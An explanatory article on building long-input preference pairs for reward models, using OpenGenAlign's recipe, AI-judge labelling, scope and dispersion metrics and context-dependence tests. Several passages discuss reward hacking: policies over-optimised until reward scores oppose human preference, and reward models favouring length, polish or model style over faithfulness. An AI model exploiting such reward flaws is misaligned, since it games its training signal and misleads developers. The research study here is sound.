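# Building long-context preference data for reward models from existing open-ended datasets

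## Reward models, preference pairs and the shortage of long-input data

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the language model (the policy model) to give answers people would prefer, or to pick the best of several answers. The reward model learns to score from preference pairs, in which somebody has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better.

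Pairs of this kind are plentiful for chat, where prompts tend to be short, but scarce for long inputs, which are prompts that contain a lot of text, such as a set of web pages, a report or a book. Researchers have therefore started to build them from existing datasets for question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (writing prose from structured records). *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) justifies its dataset by the lack of comprehensive training data or a dedicated benchmark for open-ended answers to long inputs, and *LongRM* (2025) describes current reward models as confined to short contexts. Both teams offer a remedy, so they have some interest in the gap being large. But the nine earlier open datasets that Zhang and colleagues list do support the claim of a shortage. They cover chat, safety, mathematics, code, web questions and summarisation, and none focuses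 on long inputs.

### From a pair to a training signal

Suppose a prompt asks for a short description of a restaurant and includes its database record, which lists a happy hour and a ban on dogs. One answer mentions the happy hour, and the other says dogs are welcome. Someone who can see the record marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. The preference pair consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label for which one was chosen, with no grade for either answer.

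To get from orderings to scores, most projects use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model R takes in the prompt x and one answer, and outputs a number. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of the chosen answer winning depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

P(chosen wins) = σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

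The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero into 0.5. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training most. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss. Zhang and colleagues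 write it without the minus sign and maximise it, which is equivalent.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five to every score would change nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also does not account for how much better the chosen answer is. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected ratings on a five-point scale, then merged "much better" with "better" before training and treated ties as a 50% chance for each side.

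The loss also doesn't require the reward model to use the prompt. If the better answer in most pairs is also longer or more polished, the model can reduce the loss by learning to favor length or polish. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of this. When people improved a summary with edits that also shortened it, other human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger of the two main reward models preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

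### Kinds of reward model and what they are for

The model just described outputs a number, whereas a generative reward model writes its verdict as text, such as "answer B is better". Some recent ones write out a long chain of reasoning first. Both kinds of reward model are trained to evaluate answers. An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare two answers, and it need not be trained for the task. Its verdicts can serve as labels for training a reward model.

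In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy model generates an answer and the reward model scores it. PPO then updates the policy model in small, capped steps to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N involves no further training. The policy model generates N answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and trains the policy model directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

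Nakano and colleagues used both PPO and best-of-N to optimize against the same reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same policy model 68% of the time, and preferred a PPO-trained model's answers to that baseline 58% of the time. Best-of-64 requires far more computation per question.

A flaw in the preference pairs can do disproportionate damage, because training pushes the policy model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this by penalising the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. As they relaxed the penalty, people judged its summaries better at first and then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

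### Open-ended and checkable tasks

Some training needs no reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Open-ended tasks can't be checked this way because they have no single correct answer. Two good descriptions of the same restaurant, for example, can differ in almost every word.

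A long input does not make a task open-ended. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, trained language models on 14,069 examples with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and nearly all of their effort went into questions with a known answer. In one of their eight datasets a sentence such as "Alice loves the texture of salmon" sits somewhere in a long unrelated text, among similar sentences about other foods, and the question is who enjoys eating fish. For most of the datasets the reward is a simple word count:

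reward = (words of the correct answer that appear in the model's final answer) / (words of the correct answer)

This worked well. Three models gained between 3.2 and 7.2 points on average across seven long-input benchmarks, without a single preference pair.

The rule did not work well for two of the datasets, which make up 43% of the examples. On one, a model could earn full marks by listing every candidate, and on the other, the rule did not credit a correct number in a different notation. Xu and colleagues used an AI judge to check answers on these two instead. The judge presumably still only had to match an answer to a known solution, which is much easier than deciding which of two summaries is better.

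Researchers have long scored summaries by counting words, with poor results. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched their labelers' preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models without preference training. For summaries from their improved models, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Judging open-ended answers therefore requires a person or a model to compare them.

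### The cost of reading

Three large early sets of human preferences over source texts came from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and none of their training labels required anyone to read a long source from start to finish. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and dropped every post longer than 512 tokens so the rest would fit into their models. The work still took thousands of labeler hours. Nakano and colleagues gathered about 21,500 comparisons of answers that a model had composed from web pages. Their labelers read the passages the model had quoted and judged whether these supported the answer. They did not have to research the facts themselves, but a comparison still took about ten minutes. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, worked with books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words.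 They cut each book into passages, had a model summarize the passages and then the summaries, and asked labelers to judge each step only against its immediate input.

Splitting the book into passages removed useful context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance. The model was given only the passage and described a marriage proposal. A labeler given the same passage would have had little reason to object.

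Wu and colleagues also timed their labelers, and the timings explain why they cut the books up at all. For the smallest passages, reading took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries about 1.5. Labelers therefore compared three summaries with one another after a single reading, which made three pairs. If reading takes r minutes, a comparison takes c minutes and each input yields k pairs, the cost of one pair is

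r / k + c

or 2.5 / 3 + 1.5, about 2.3 minutes. A whole book took over 12 hours to read. Put that in for r, leave everything else as it was, and a pair costs about four hours, almost all of it reading. Squeezing more pairs out of each book would lower the bill, but pairs from the same text are correlated, and a reward model presumably learns less from a hundred pairs about one novel than from one pair about each of a hundred. By their own estimate, the labour behind 100,000 labels on small tasks would have bought summaries of at most 2,000 distinct books.

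Price rules out whole-book labelling more than any limit on people's ability to do it. For their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues paid two labelers to read each of 40 books in full. The two agreed on the relative quality of the model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, compared with 72% agreement between labelers in the Reddit data. But at 12 hours a book for each labeler, the 40 inputs required about 960 hours of reading.

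More recent labelling practice adds to the reading because several people judge each sample. One person's judgement is noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler, but they usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-labelled dataset of chat and coding answers, required three to five independent annotators for every sample. If the input were long, each annotator would have to read all of it.

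Long answers also add annotation time, which is easy to confuse with the time added by long inputs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to make a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query, with no book or stack of documents to read as well.

Labelers could skim. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the mouse movements of annotators comparing answers and found that they returned to an answer in roughly half of all trials but rarely to the prompt. Annotators agreed less when reading times were longer, possibly because hard pairs take longer to read and divide people more. The study covered ordinary preference annotation, not book-length prompts. Still, if people seldom return to the prompt in ordinary comparisons, it seems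 optimistic to expect them to check each claim in two answers against 60,000 tokens of source material. Labels from people who have not checked are of little use for teaching a reward model to check.

### What an existing dataset supplies

Using an existing dataset removes part of this work. A source dataset (one whose inputs researchers reuse for preference pairs) provides material that nobody invented for the purpose, usually a question or task to go with it, and sometimes a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues chose three. WebGLM, a question-answering dataset, has real questions, each with web passages and an answer. XSum has BBC news articles, each with a short summary. The Yelp data consist of business records such as the restaurant's, and the researchers had to write the instruction to turn a record into prose.

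An example from an existing open-ended dataset has a reference answer, but no second answer and no verdict on which is better. References are often not good enough to be labeled as the chosen answer by default, with any model's answer as the rejected one. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a fairly small model with preference training to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a well-known collection of news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. Nakano and colleagues found that people preferred their best model's answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Many pairs that treat the reference as the chosen answer would therefore have their labels reversed, and those pairs produce the largest gradients in the Bradley-Terry loss.

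So both the competing answers and the verdict on them have to come from somewhere else, and the judge needs access to the input. Zhang and colleagues took the answers from a pool of twelve language models and used another model, OpenAI's o3, as the judge.

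## What makes a judgement a long-context judgement

Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks in OpenGenAlign as long-context, though an input can be a restaurant's database record. *LongRM* uses the same term for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which is the length of a novel. The term can mean that the input has many tokens, that the answers are long, that the relevant evidence is scattered across the input, or that the input is needed to tell which answer is better. Any of these can occur without the others, and a dataset that trains a reward model to handle one may do little to help it handle the rest.

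### Long inputs and long answers

Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer combined. They then trained policy models with PPO, allowing up to 4,096 tokens for the prompt and another 2,048 for the answer. They don't report how long their inputs actually are.

OpenGenAlign's inputs are probably much shorter than the ceiling. The nearest measurement comes from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus for studying hallucination (statements that the input does not support). Five of the six people behind OpenGenAlign worked on it, and one of its tasks also turns Yelp records into prose. The inputs for that task averaged 354 in length, with a maximum of 1,253, presumably counted in words. The match is imperfect because *RAGTruth* kept only eight attributes of each business and added up to three customer reviews. For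 WebGLM and XSum, the corpus has only similar data. Questions with three web passages averaged 243, and articles from CNN and the Daily Mail averaged 648. Typical inputs in OpenGenAlign could be twice as long as these and still fit well under the ceiling.

Long-RewardBench, the benchmark that accompanies LongRM, starts about where OpenGenAlign stops. Its 1,900 samples fall into six groups by length:

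| Length group (tokens) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 445 | 341 | 296 | 287 | 266 | 265 |

The team gives the benchmark's overall length range as 4K to 128K in one place and 0K to 128K in another, so the shortest group may include prompts under 4,096 tokens. OpenGenAlign therefore overlaps in length with at most that one group, which makes up under a quarter of the benchmark.

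OpenGenAlign's answers are short too, and the WebGLM task asks for only a few sentences. Yet in a table comparing their dataset with others, Zhang and colleagues list its domain as "long-form generation", which usually refers to long answers. Judging long answers is a separate problem, and *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for it. The better answers average 3,208 tokens, the worse ones 2,741, and the longest runs to 36,545. The prompt can be a single line. If it asks for a story about a lighthouse, a judge has almost no context to read before the several thousand tokens of the story itself, and many of the faults to look for are internal to the story, such as a character whose name changes halfway through.

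Huang and colleagues also planted errors in long answers. They took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, inserted false facts or harmful phrases into one copy and correct or harmless counterparts at the same places in another, and checked which copy a model preferred. GPT-4o, a generative model from 2024, did worse as the answers grew, and worse when the error was in the middle than at either end. A reward model that outputs a number was less affected by length, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that training caused this bias, because each training example begins with an instruction shared by both answers and the differences come later. If they are right, such a model may also neglect long inputs, which come first and are the same for both answers.

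### How the evidence lies in the input

Researchers who describe a task only by its token count risk applying conclusions from one kind of task to a very different one. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) criticised the field for this in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* and proposed two further properties, scope and dispersion. Scope is the minimum amount of information needed to do the task. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find. It increases when the information is more obscure, when more irrelevant text separates its parts, or when it appears in fewer places in the document.

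Their example uses four tasks on the same text, the Wikipedia article on New York City, so the number of tokens stays constant. Giving the city's population requires one easily found figure, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the article's syllables requires all of the text, but the syllables are easy to find, so scope is high and dispersion is low. Determining whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires information from at least two separate places. Explaining what makes the city prominent on the world stage involves both high scope and high dispersion.

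Goldman and colleagues deliberately kept these definitions informal and used their own judgement to place existing benchmarks on the two scales. They concluded that few tasks were demanding on both. They rated summarisation very high on dispersion because the important facts are mixed in with unimportant ones. They also appear to count XSum as a short-context task, since they cite a 2018 paper by XSum's lead author, Shashi Narayan, as the short counterpart of long-document summarisation.

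Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned the two properties into numbers. Let L be the number of tokens in the input, S the number of tokens of evidence, and H the distance in tokens from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one passage and 1 if the evidence reaches from the first token to the last. A third property, reasoning depth, is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Looking up the release years of two films is one step, because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the years is a second.

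The formulas depart from Goldman and colleagues in two ways that matter for synthetic data. They define scope as a proportion, so adding filler lowers it even though a reader needs the same evidence. They also define dispersion by position only, so a fact stated plainly counts the same as one buried in legal jargon.

Qin and colleagues applied these measures to LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and tested four models on it. Within a task, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of input length was associated with a drop of 1.66 percentage points in the models' scores. The corresponding drops were 2.14 points for scope, 1.60 for reasoning depth and 1.10 for dispersion. These differences are modest and correlational, and the models were answering questions rather than judging answers. Still, the drops for scope and depth were about as large as the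 drop for length, which supports the complaint about relying on token counts.

By these measures, OpenGenAlign is less trivial than its token counts suggest. A complete description of a restaurant uses nearly the whole record, so its scope is close to 100%, and a summary may draw on any part of the article. In LURCH, the median input has 103,000 tokens and the median scope is 0.66%, which very roughly implies 700 tokens of evidence per question. A judge who reads a whole news article for OpenGenAlign may handle about as much evidence, but without the roughly 100,000 tokens of other text in a LURCH input.

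### Two tests of context dependence

In the last sense, a pair is context-dependent to the degree that changing or removing the input material changes the right verdict or makes it unknowable. This definition suggests two tests, one that changes the material and one that removes it.

In the removal test, the judge gives a new verdict on the same question and answers without seeing the source material. A judge who still picks the labelled answer much more than half the time didn't need the input, perhaps because the better answer was also better written or because general knowledge was enough. The change test checks whether the verdict flips when the input is edited so that the other answer becomes the right one. For example, the restaurant's record lists a happy hour and a ban on dogs. If an edited record allows dogs and drops the happy hour, the answer that said dogs were welcome becomes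 the faithful one and the answer that mentioned the happy hour becomes the hallucination. If only the entry on dogs changes, both answers are faithful and the verdict has to depend on something else.

The removal test mostly identifies weak pairs, while the change test identifies weak reward models. A model that has learned what good answers tend to look like can score well on a dataset and still fail the change test.

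*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which every pair should pass both. Each prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, and the answer preferred under one context is rejected under the other. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamins and the history of the Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first should win if the context is a request for nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if it is a request for the economic impact on the food industry. In a second version of the dataset, the context describes a situation instead, such as a high school student's preparation for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the material. In a check of 100 samples from each version, people agreed with the labels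 97% of the time for the first version and 95% for the second.

Pitis and colleagues then ran nine models with and without the context. Without it, every model scored between 49% and 53%, as it should if the preferences depend on context. With a one-sentence criterion as context, the eight models not trained on the dataset scored between 68% and 93%. The ninth, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the dataset, scored 98.5%.

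Preference Bench, an older dataset in the same experiment, also supplies a context with every pair, but it fails the removal test. The nine models scored between 80% and 95% without the context, and adding it raised no model's score by much more than two points. So a dataset can supply context with every pair even if judges rarely need to read it.

The researchers also tried an adversarial version of the change test, telling the models that the purpose was to collect bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with nearly all the original labels. On Preference Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 87% of them, about as many as it had with no context. GPT-4 Turbo did better but still agreed with 31%. These models date from 2024, but a year later *LongRM* reported a similar failure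 in reward models, which gave verdicts that ignored the material when inputs were long.

The verdicts in this dataset depend almost entirely on the context, but each context is only a sentence or a short paragraph. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the contexts to make the verdict easy once someone has read them, so high scores are weak evidence that a model can search through a document.

Zhang and colleagues report neither test for OpenGenAlign. The Yelp pairs would probably do best, since few models will know whether a particular restaurant in Nashville admits dogs. WebGLM looks more doubtful. One of its questions asks why the grades of petrol at American pumps are nearly always ten cents apart, and a judge could assess two answers to that from general knowledge. One of the criteria for WebGLM answers is also whether they cite their sources, which a judge can check without opening the sources. It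 would be easy to rerun the benchmark's 1,500 test pairs with the inputs blanked out to find out.

### Three cases

The following cases use illustrative lengths to show how the meanings differ. In the first two cases, the decisive sentence is 30 tokens long. In the contract, the clause and its amendment are 100 tokens each, and the span from the start of the clause to the end of the amendment is 28,000 tokens.

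| Case | Input tokens | Scope | Dispersion | Long input? | Context-dependent? | Evidence combined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short article, one answer makes a subtle false claim | 600 | 5% | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Large file, the answer is in one sentence | 100,000 | 0.03% | 0 | Yes | Yes, unless the fact is widely known | No |
| Contract, an amendment near the end changes an early clause | 30,000 | 0.67% | 0.93 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

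Suppose that, according to an article, the council closed a bridge before a flood, but the more polished of two summaries puts the closure after the flood. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a judge without the article has to guess and will probably choose the polished summary. This judgement is demanding and depends on the context, even though the input takes only two or three minutes to read. OpenGenAlign can supply many such pairs.

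The large file is harder only because the judge has to search it. Once the judge finds the sentence, the comparison is the same as before. Xu and colleagues' question about who enjoys eating fish is another example.

That changes if one of the answers adds a detail that the file never mentions. The question is the same, but no single sentence refutes the detail, so a judge has to check the entire file instead of 0.03% of it to establish that the detail has no support. This is common. Niu and colleagues found that models invented unsupported details considerably more often than they contradicted their sources, especially in question answering. Searching a 600-token article for support takes almost no effort, so a reward model's performance on short inputs is a poor guide to how well it will search a large file.

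Suppose clause 4 of the contract sets a notice period of 60 days and the amendment changes it to 90. One answer gives 60 days and quotes clause 4 word for word, and the other gives 90 days. A judge who stops at the first relevant passage will choose the wrong answer because the quotation supports it. The model that misread the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* made much the same mistake.

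The contract doesn't have to be long for this to happen. If it were cut to 3,000 tokens, with 2,800 from the start of the clause to the end of the amendment, dispersion would still be 0.93, and the pair would fit within OpenGenAlign's limit. Short source datasets can therefore teach a reward model to combine evidence, provided that the chosen sources contain later text that overrides earlier text, which is rare in restaurant records.

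### The same skill at any length?

Someone who uses short source datasets can reply that most of these distinctions don't matter, because grounding an answer in supplied text is the same skill at any length. The reward model finds the passage relevant to a claim and compares the two. *LongRM* relies on a version of this idea when it has a strong model judge answers against short extracts and then restores the surrounding text without changing the verdict.

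An inequality from Pitis and colleagues helps to pin down what the reply assumes. They derived it for a model that first works out which context applies and then judges by it, but it holds equally well with a passage of evidence in place of their context:

error ≤ |Δ(e) − D(e)| + |D(e) − D(ê)|

Here e is the evidence that bears on the two answers, and ê is the evidence the reward model uses. Δ is the true difference in quality between the answers, and D is the model's estimate of it. The first term covers mistakes the model would make even if it used the right passage. The second covers mistakes caused by using the wrong passage or none.

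The defence is convincing for the first term. Comparing a claim with a sentence is the same task wherever the sentence came from, and short inputs are an efficient way to train it. But the second term will usually be small for a 600-token article, because there is little other text to search. Training on such articles therefore does little to teach a model to keep the term small when 99,970 other tokens surround the sentence.

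In the large file, a judge seems to have an easier search than a model that has to write the answer, because the answers show the judge what to look for. In the contract, though, a judge who follows the wrong answer goes straight to clause 4.

Existing results support a limited version of the defence, that extra length does less harm when the evidence is all in one place. In Qin and colleagues' data, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of input length lowered performance by 1.13 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.01 points when it was dispersed. They describe the first result as relatively stable and the second as a sharp drop, which overstates a difference of less than one point.

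Huang and colleagues offer some support from reward models. They sorted 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by answer length and trained separate models on each group. The models that output a number, as Zhang and colleagues' does, judged long answers about equally well whichever group they were trained on. Generative reward models did better after training on longer answers. However, this experiment varied the length of the answers rather than the input. A reward model can more easily ignore a long input, because the input is not what it is judging. *LongRM* reports that several models that do well on shorter prompts have accuracy near or below chance once the input reaches about 4,000 tokens.

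A direct test would change only the length. Qin and colleagues suggest doing this for question answering by varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. For reward models, one could take the pair about the bridge and surround the article with others to make inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The answers, the decisive sentence and the right verdict would stay the same. The added articles must not support or contradict either summary, but some should be about other bridges and floods, since the original would be easy to spot among articles on unrelated subjects. A second series would hold the length fixed and move the contract's clause and amendment further apart.

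Each input would also need a second version, with the decisive sentence edited to reverse the correct verdict. Otherwise a reward model could keep its accuracy at every length by favouring answers that look good.

The most important comparison is between two reward models trained from the same base model on the same pairs, one with the original short inputs and the other with padded ones. If the short-input model performs as well as the padded one in both series, the defence holds and short source datasets are good enough for this purpose. If it performs as well on the bridge series but worse on the contract series, developers could trust it with lookups in long files but would need other data for documents whose parts modify one another.

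## Building pairs from question answering, data-to-text and summarisation

A comparison between training on short inputs and training on padded ones is only as reliable as the labels on the pairs. An AI judge produced every label in OpenGenAlign, and people checked a sample of 300. Having a person label each of the 34,500 pairs in the training and test sets once would take 5,750 hours, at the ten minutes per comparison that Nakano and colleagues' labelers took.

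### From source to label

The method starts with an input from one of the three source datasets and a short instruction. For WebGLM, the instruction is to answer the question from the web passages and refer to the source. For Yelp, it is to write an overview of the business using only its record in JSON, a text format that lists each field's name with its value. For XSum, it is to summarise the article, with no mention of length.

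Zhang and colleagues then draw two models at random from their pool of twelve and have each write an answer. The pool contains models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, as well as the open models Qwen-2, InternLM-2, Mistral and several generations and sizes of Meta's Llama. The researchers deliberately included some much weaker models because they wanted poor answers as well as good ones. Twelve models make 66 possible pairings, so each should account for about 500 of the 33,000 training pairs.

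Next, o3 receives the source material and both answers, marked A and B. It compares them on three or four criteria, writes a brief explanation and names the better one. The required format does not allow a tie. Zhang and colleagues collect three verdicts for every pair, and the answer that wins at least two becomes the chosen answer.

Each source dataset supplies 11,000 pairs for training the reward model, 3,000 items for development and 500 pairs for testing. The three development sets, 9,000 items in total, provide prompts for training policy models with PPO, whereas development data are usually used to tune a model's settings.

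### The criteria and their order

The first requirement is faithfulness, which means an answer may contain only what the supplied material supports, even if that material is wrong. If a passage gives a wrong date, the answer should use that date even when the model could supply the right one. An answer that silently corrects the source counts as a hallucination.

Completeness comes second and requires an answer to use all the relevant material and address every part of the instruction. Concision, which Zhang and colleagues call verbosity, requires the answer to do this without padding. Attribution applies only to WebGLM and requires the answer to cite the passages that support its factual claims. In the WebGLM prompt, concision matters only when answers are equally faithful and complete, and attribution only when they are otherwise equal.

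The prompts vary more than this ranking suggests. Those for WebGLM and Yelp end with an instruction to focus primarily on faithfulness and completeness. The XSum prompt ends by telling o3 to decide using the criteria above, and it does not mark concision as secondary. o3 therefore has more discretion with summaries, where the trade-off between completeness and concision is hardest to avoid.

None of the prompts has numerical weights either. Let Δf, Δc and Δs be answer A's lead over answer B in faithfulness, completeness and concision, with negative values where B is ahead. A judge that trades the criteria off against each other prefers A when

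w_f Δf + w_c Δc + w_s Δs > 0

where each w is the weight of one criterion. A stricter judge would look at completeness only when the two answers were equally faithful, which amounts to making w_f enormous. "Highest priority", the phrase in two of the prompts, could mean either.

### One article, two summaries

Suppose an XSum article reports that a fire destroyed the roof of the public baths in the town of Harrowby on Tuesday night. Forty firefighters attended and no one was injured. The baths had shut for repairs in March and were due to reopen in September. Investigators have not yet entered the building.

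One model from the pool writes summary A: a fire destroyed the roof of the Harrowby baths on Tuesday night, and there were no injuries. The other writes summary B, which gives the same facts and adds the firefighters, the repairs and the planned reopening. Summary B also attributes the fire to an electrical fault, which is not in the article.

Summary A is faithful but thin. It has one fewer invented detail than summary B but omits three more facts. If the two are equally concise, a judge that trades off the criteria prefers A only if one invented detail counts for more than three omitted facts (w_f > 3w_c). A strict judge prefers A whatever the weights. If o3's three verdicts are A, B and A, summary A becomes the chosen answer and B the rejected one.

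The training example then consists of the article, the two summaries and the label, but not o3's reasons. A reward model can lower its loss on this pair by penalising the invented cause, or equally well by penalising long summaries or summaries that mention September. Most of these accidental patterns will not hold in other pairs, but the model may still learn any that recur throughout the data.

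If someone deleted the electrical fault from B and changed nothing else, the resulting third summary would be better than both A and B. Pairing it with B would make the intended lesson much clearer, because the invented detail would be the only difference between the two answers. OpenGenAlign's recipe doesn't produce pairs like this, because the answers are written independently by two different models and differ in many ways.

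### Three ways of labelling

Zhang and colleagues first released the dataset in January 2025 as RAG-Reward and have changed the labelling method twice since. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search has found.

| Version | Judge | How the label is decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o | Count of criteria won, ties discarded | 71% |
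| Second | o3-mini | Overall verdict with weighted criteria | 81% |
| Third | o3 | Overall verdict with weighted criteria, majority of three | 81% |

Counting criteria is a poor way to label the Harrowby pair. Summary A wins on faithfulness and B on completeness, so concision decides the label even though it matters least. If the judge rates A as more concise, A wins by two to one. If it rates B's extra sentence as a better use of space, B wins by the same margin despite its invented cause. If it rates them equal on concision, the pair is a tie and is dropped. The rule can therefore mislabel or discard pairs in which the two main criteria conflict, which are the most useful pairs for training a reward model. That is a good reason to abandon the rule, regardless of what happened to the agreement figure.

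It is unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from abandoning it, because the judge changed at the same time. GPT-4o answers directly, while o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Zhang and colleagues say they compared GPT-4o with o3 and found reasoning models better at labelling, but they give no figures. They also found no significant difference between having o3 assess the criteria separately and having it assess them all in one prompt. That finding concerns how the judge examines the answers, so it doesn't show whether a count or a weighted verdict is the better way to combine the results.

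Testing the two missing combinations, GPT-4o with a weighted verdict and o3-mini with a count, would settle the matter. Running both on a few hundred pairs already judged by people would cost very little.

The change from the second version to the third is also hard to interpret. A stronger judge and two extra votes should have helped, but agreement stayed at 81%. Zhang and colleagues give the same figure in the abstract of the version that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. Perhaps neither change had much effect, or perhaps the remaining disagreements are over pairs that people also disagree on, in which case no judge could do much better.

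### What 81% agreement means

For the human check in the third version, Zhang and colleagues hired US citizens who had majored in journalism. Three annotators compared the answers in each of 100 random pairs per dataset, using the same criteria as o3. The majority's choice matched o3's on 77% of the WebGLM pairs, 83% of the Yelp pairs and 82% of the XSum pairs.

These are small samples. If n pairs produce an agreement rate of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

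margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 81% rate on 300 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction, so the true rate probably lies between 77% and 85%. WebGLM's 77% on 100 pairs has a margin of about 8 points. The 6-point gap between WebGLM and Yelp has a margin of 11 points, so it is weak evidence that question answering is harder to label. The rise from 71% to 81% is unlikely to be due to chance if the first check also covered about 300 pairs, because the margin on that 10-point difference would be 7 points.

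o3's 81% agreement with the annotators is a little over 60% of the way from chance (50%) to perfect agreement. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' data and nearly 80% of the time in Wu and colleagues', which suggests that o3 agrees with the annotators about as often as people tend to agree with each other.

o3 still disagreed with the annotators on 58 of the 300 pairs. At the same rate, people would overturn about 6,400 of the 33,000 training labels, or somewhere between 5,000 and 8,000 once sampling error is included. Whether these labels are errors depends on how often the three annotators agreed among themselves, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. o3 was probably wrong where all three opposed it, but where they split two to one, the answers may have been so close that either label would do. A count of unanimous and split votes on the 58 pairs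 would show which case is more common.

The annotators also applied the researchers' criteria, so the check measures how well o3 follows those criteria. If people were asked only which summary they would rather read, they might answer quite differently. They might well prefer summary B, since few readers would notice that the article never mentions an electrical fault.

### Consistency, votes and correctness

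Zhang and colleagues also reported how consistent the judge was with itself for the two earlier versions: 93% and 97%. High consistency does not imply accuracy, since a judge that always picked answer A would be 100% consistent but, with the answers in random order, right only half the time.

o3-mini's high consistency makes its 19% disagreement with people look worse. If that disagreement came from random slips, independent on every run, two runs would give the same verdict about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). Since o3-mini gives the same verdict 97% of the time, it must be repeating most of the choices that people disagree with.

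The same arithmetic suggests that taking three votes achieves little. Say the judge has a usual verdict on each pair and departs from it with probability d. Two runs then agree with probability

(1 − d)² + d²

which comes to 97% when d is about 1.5%. A majority of three would depart from the usual verdict less than 0.1% of the time. Voting would therefore change the label on about 1.4% of pairs, or fewer than 500 of the 33,000, at three times the cost. This assumes that o3 is about as consistent as o3-mini and equally steady on every pair. In practice slips presumably cluster in close pairs, where votes do the most good and the label matters least.

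Majority voting helps much more when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each matched the human verdict 81% of the time and erred independently, their majority would match it about 91% of the time. Real judges share training data and tendencies, so their majority would be less accurate than this, but three different models should still do better than one model run three times.

### What random pairing puts into the data

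Drawing two models at random takes little effort and gives varied answers. The faults in those answers, such as omissions and inventions, are ones the models made without being told to. The drawback is that the two answers come from different models as well as differing in quality.

Suppose o3 rates a strong model's answer above a weak model's in 90% of pairs. Always choosing the strong model's answer would then match 90% of the labels on those pairs, without reading any of the answers. A reward model isn't told which model wrote each answer, but language models' writing has recognisable patterns. Some open by announcing a summary, some use bulleted lists, and some repeat the question. If the weaker models in the pool share such a pattern, a reward model can learn to penalise it instead of checking the answer against the source.

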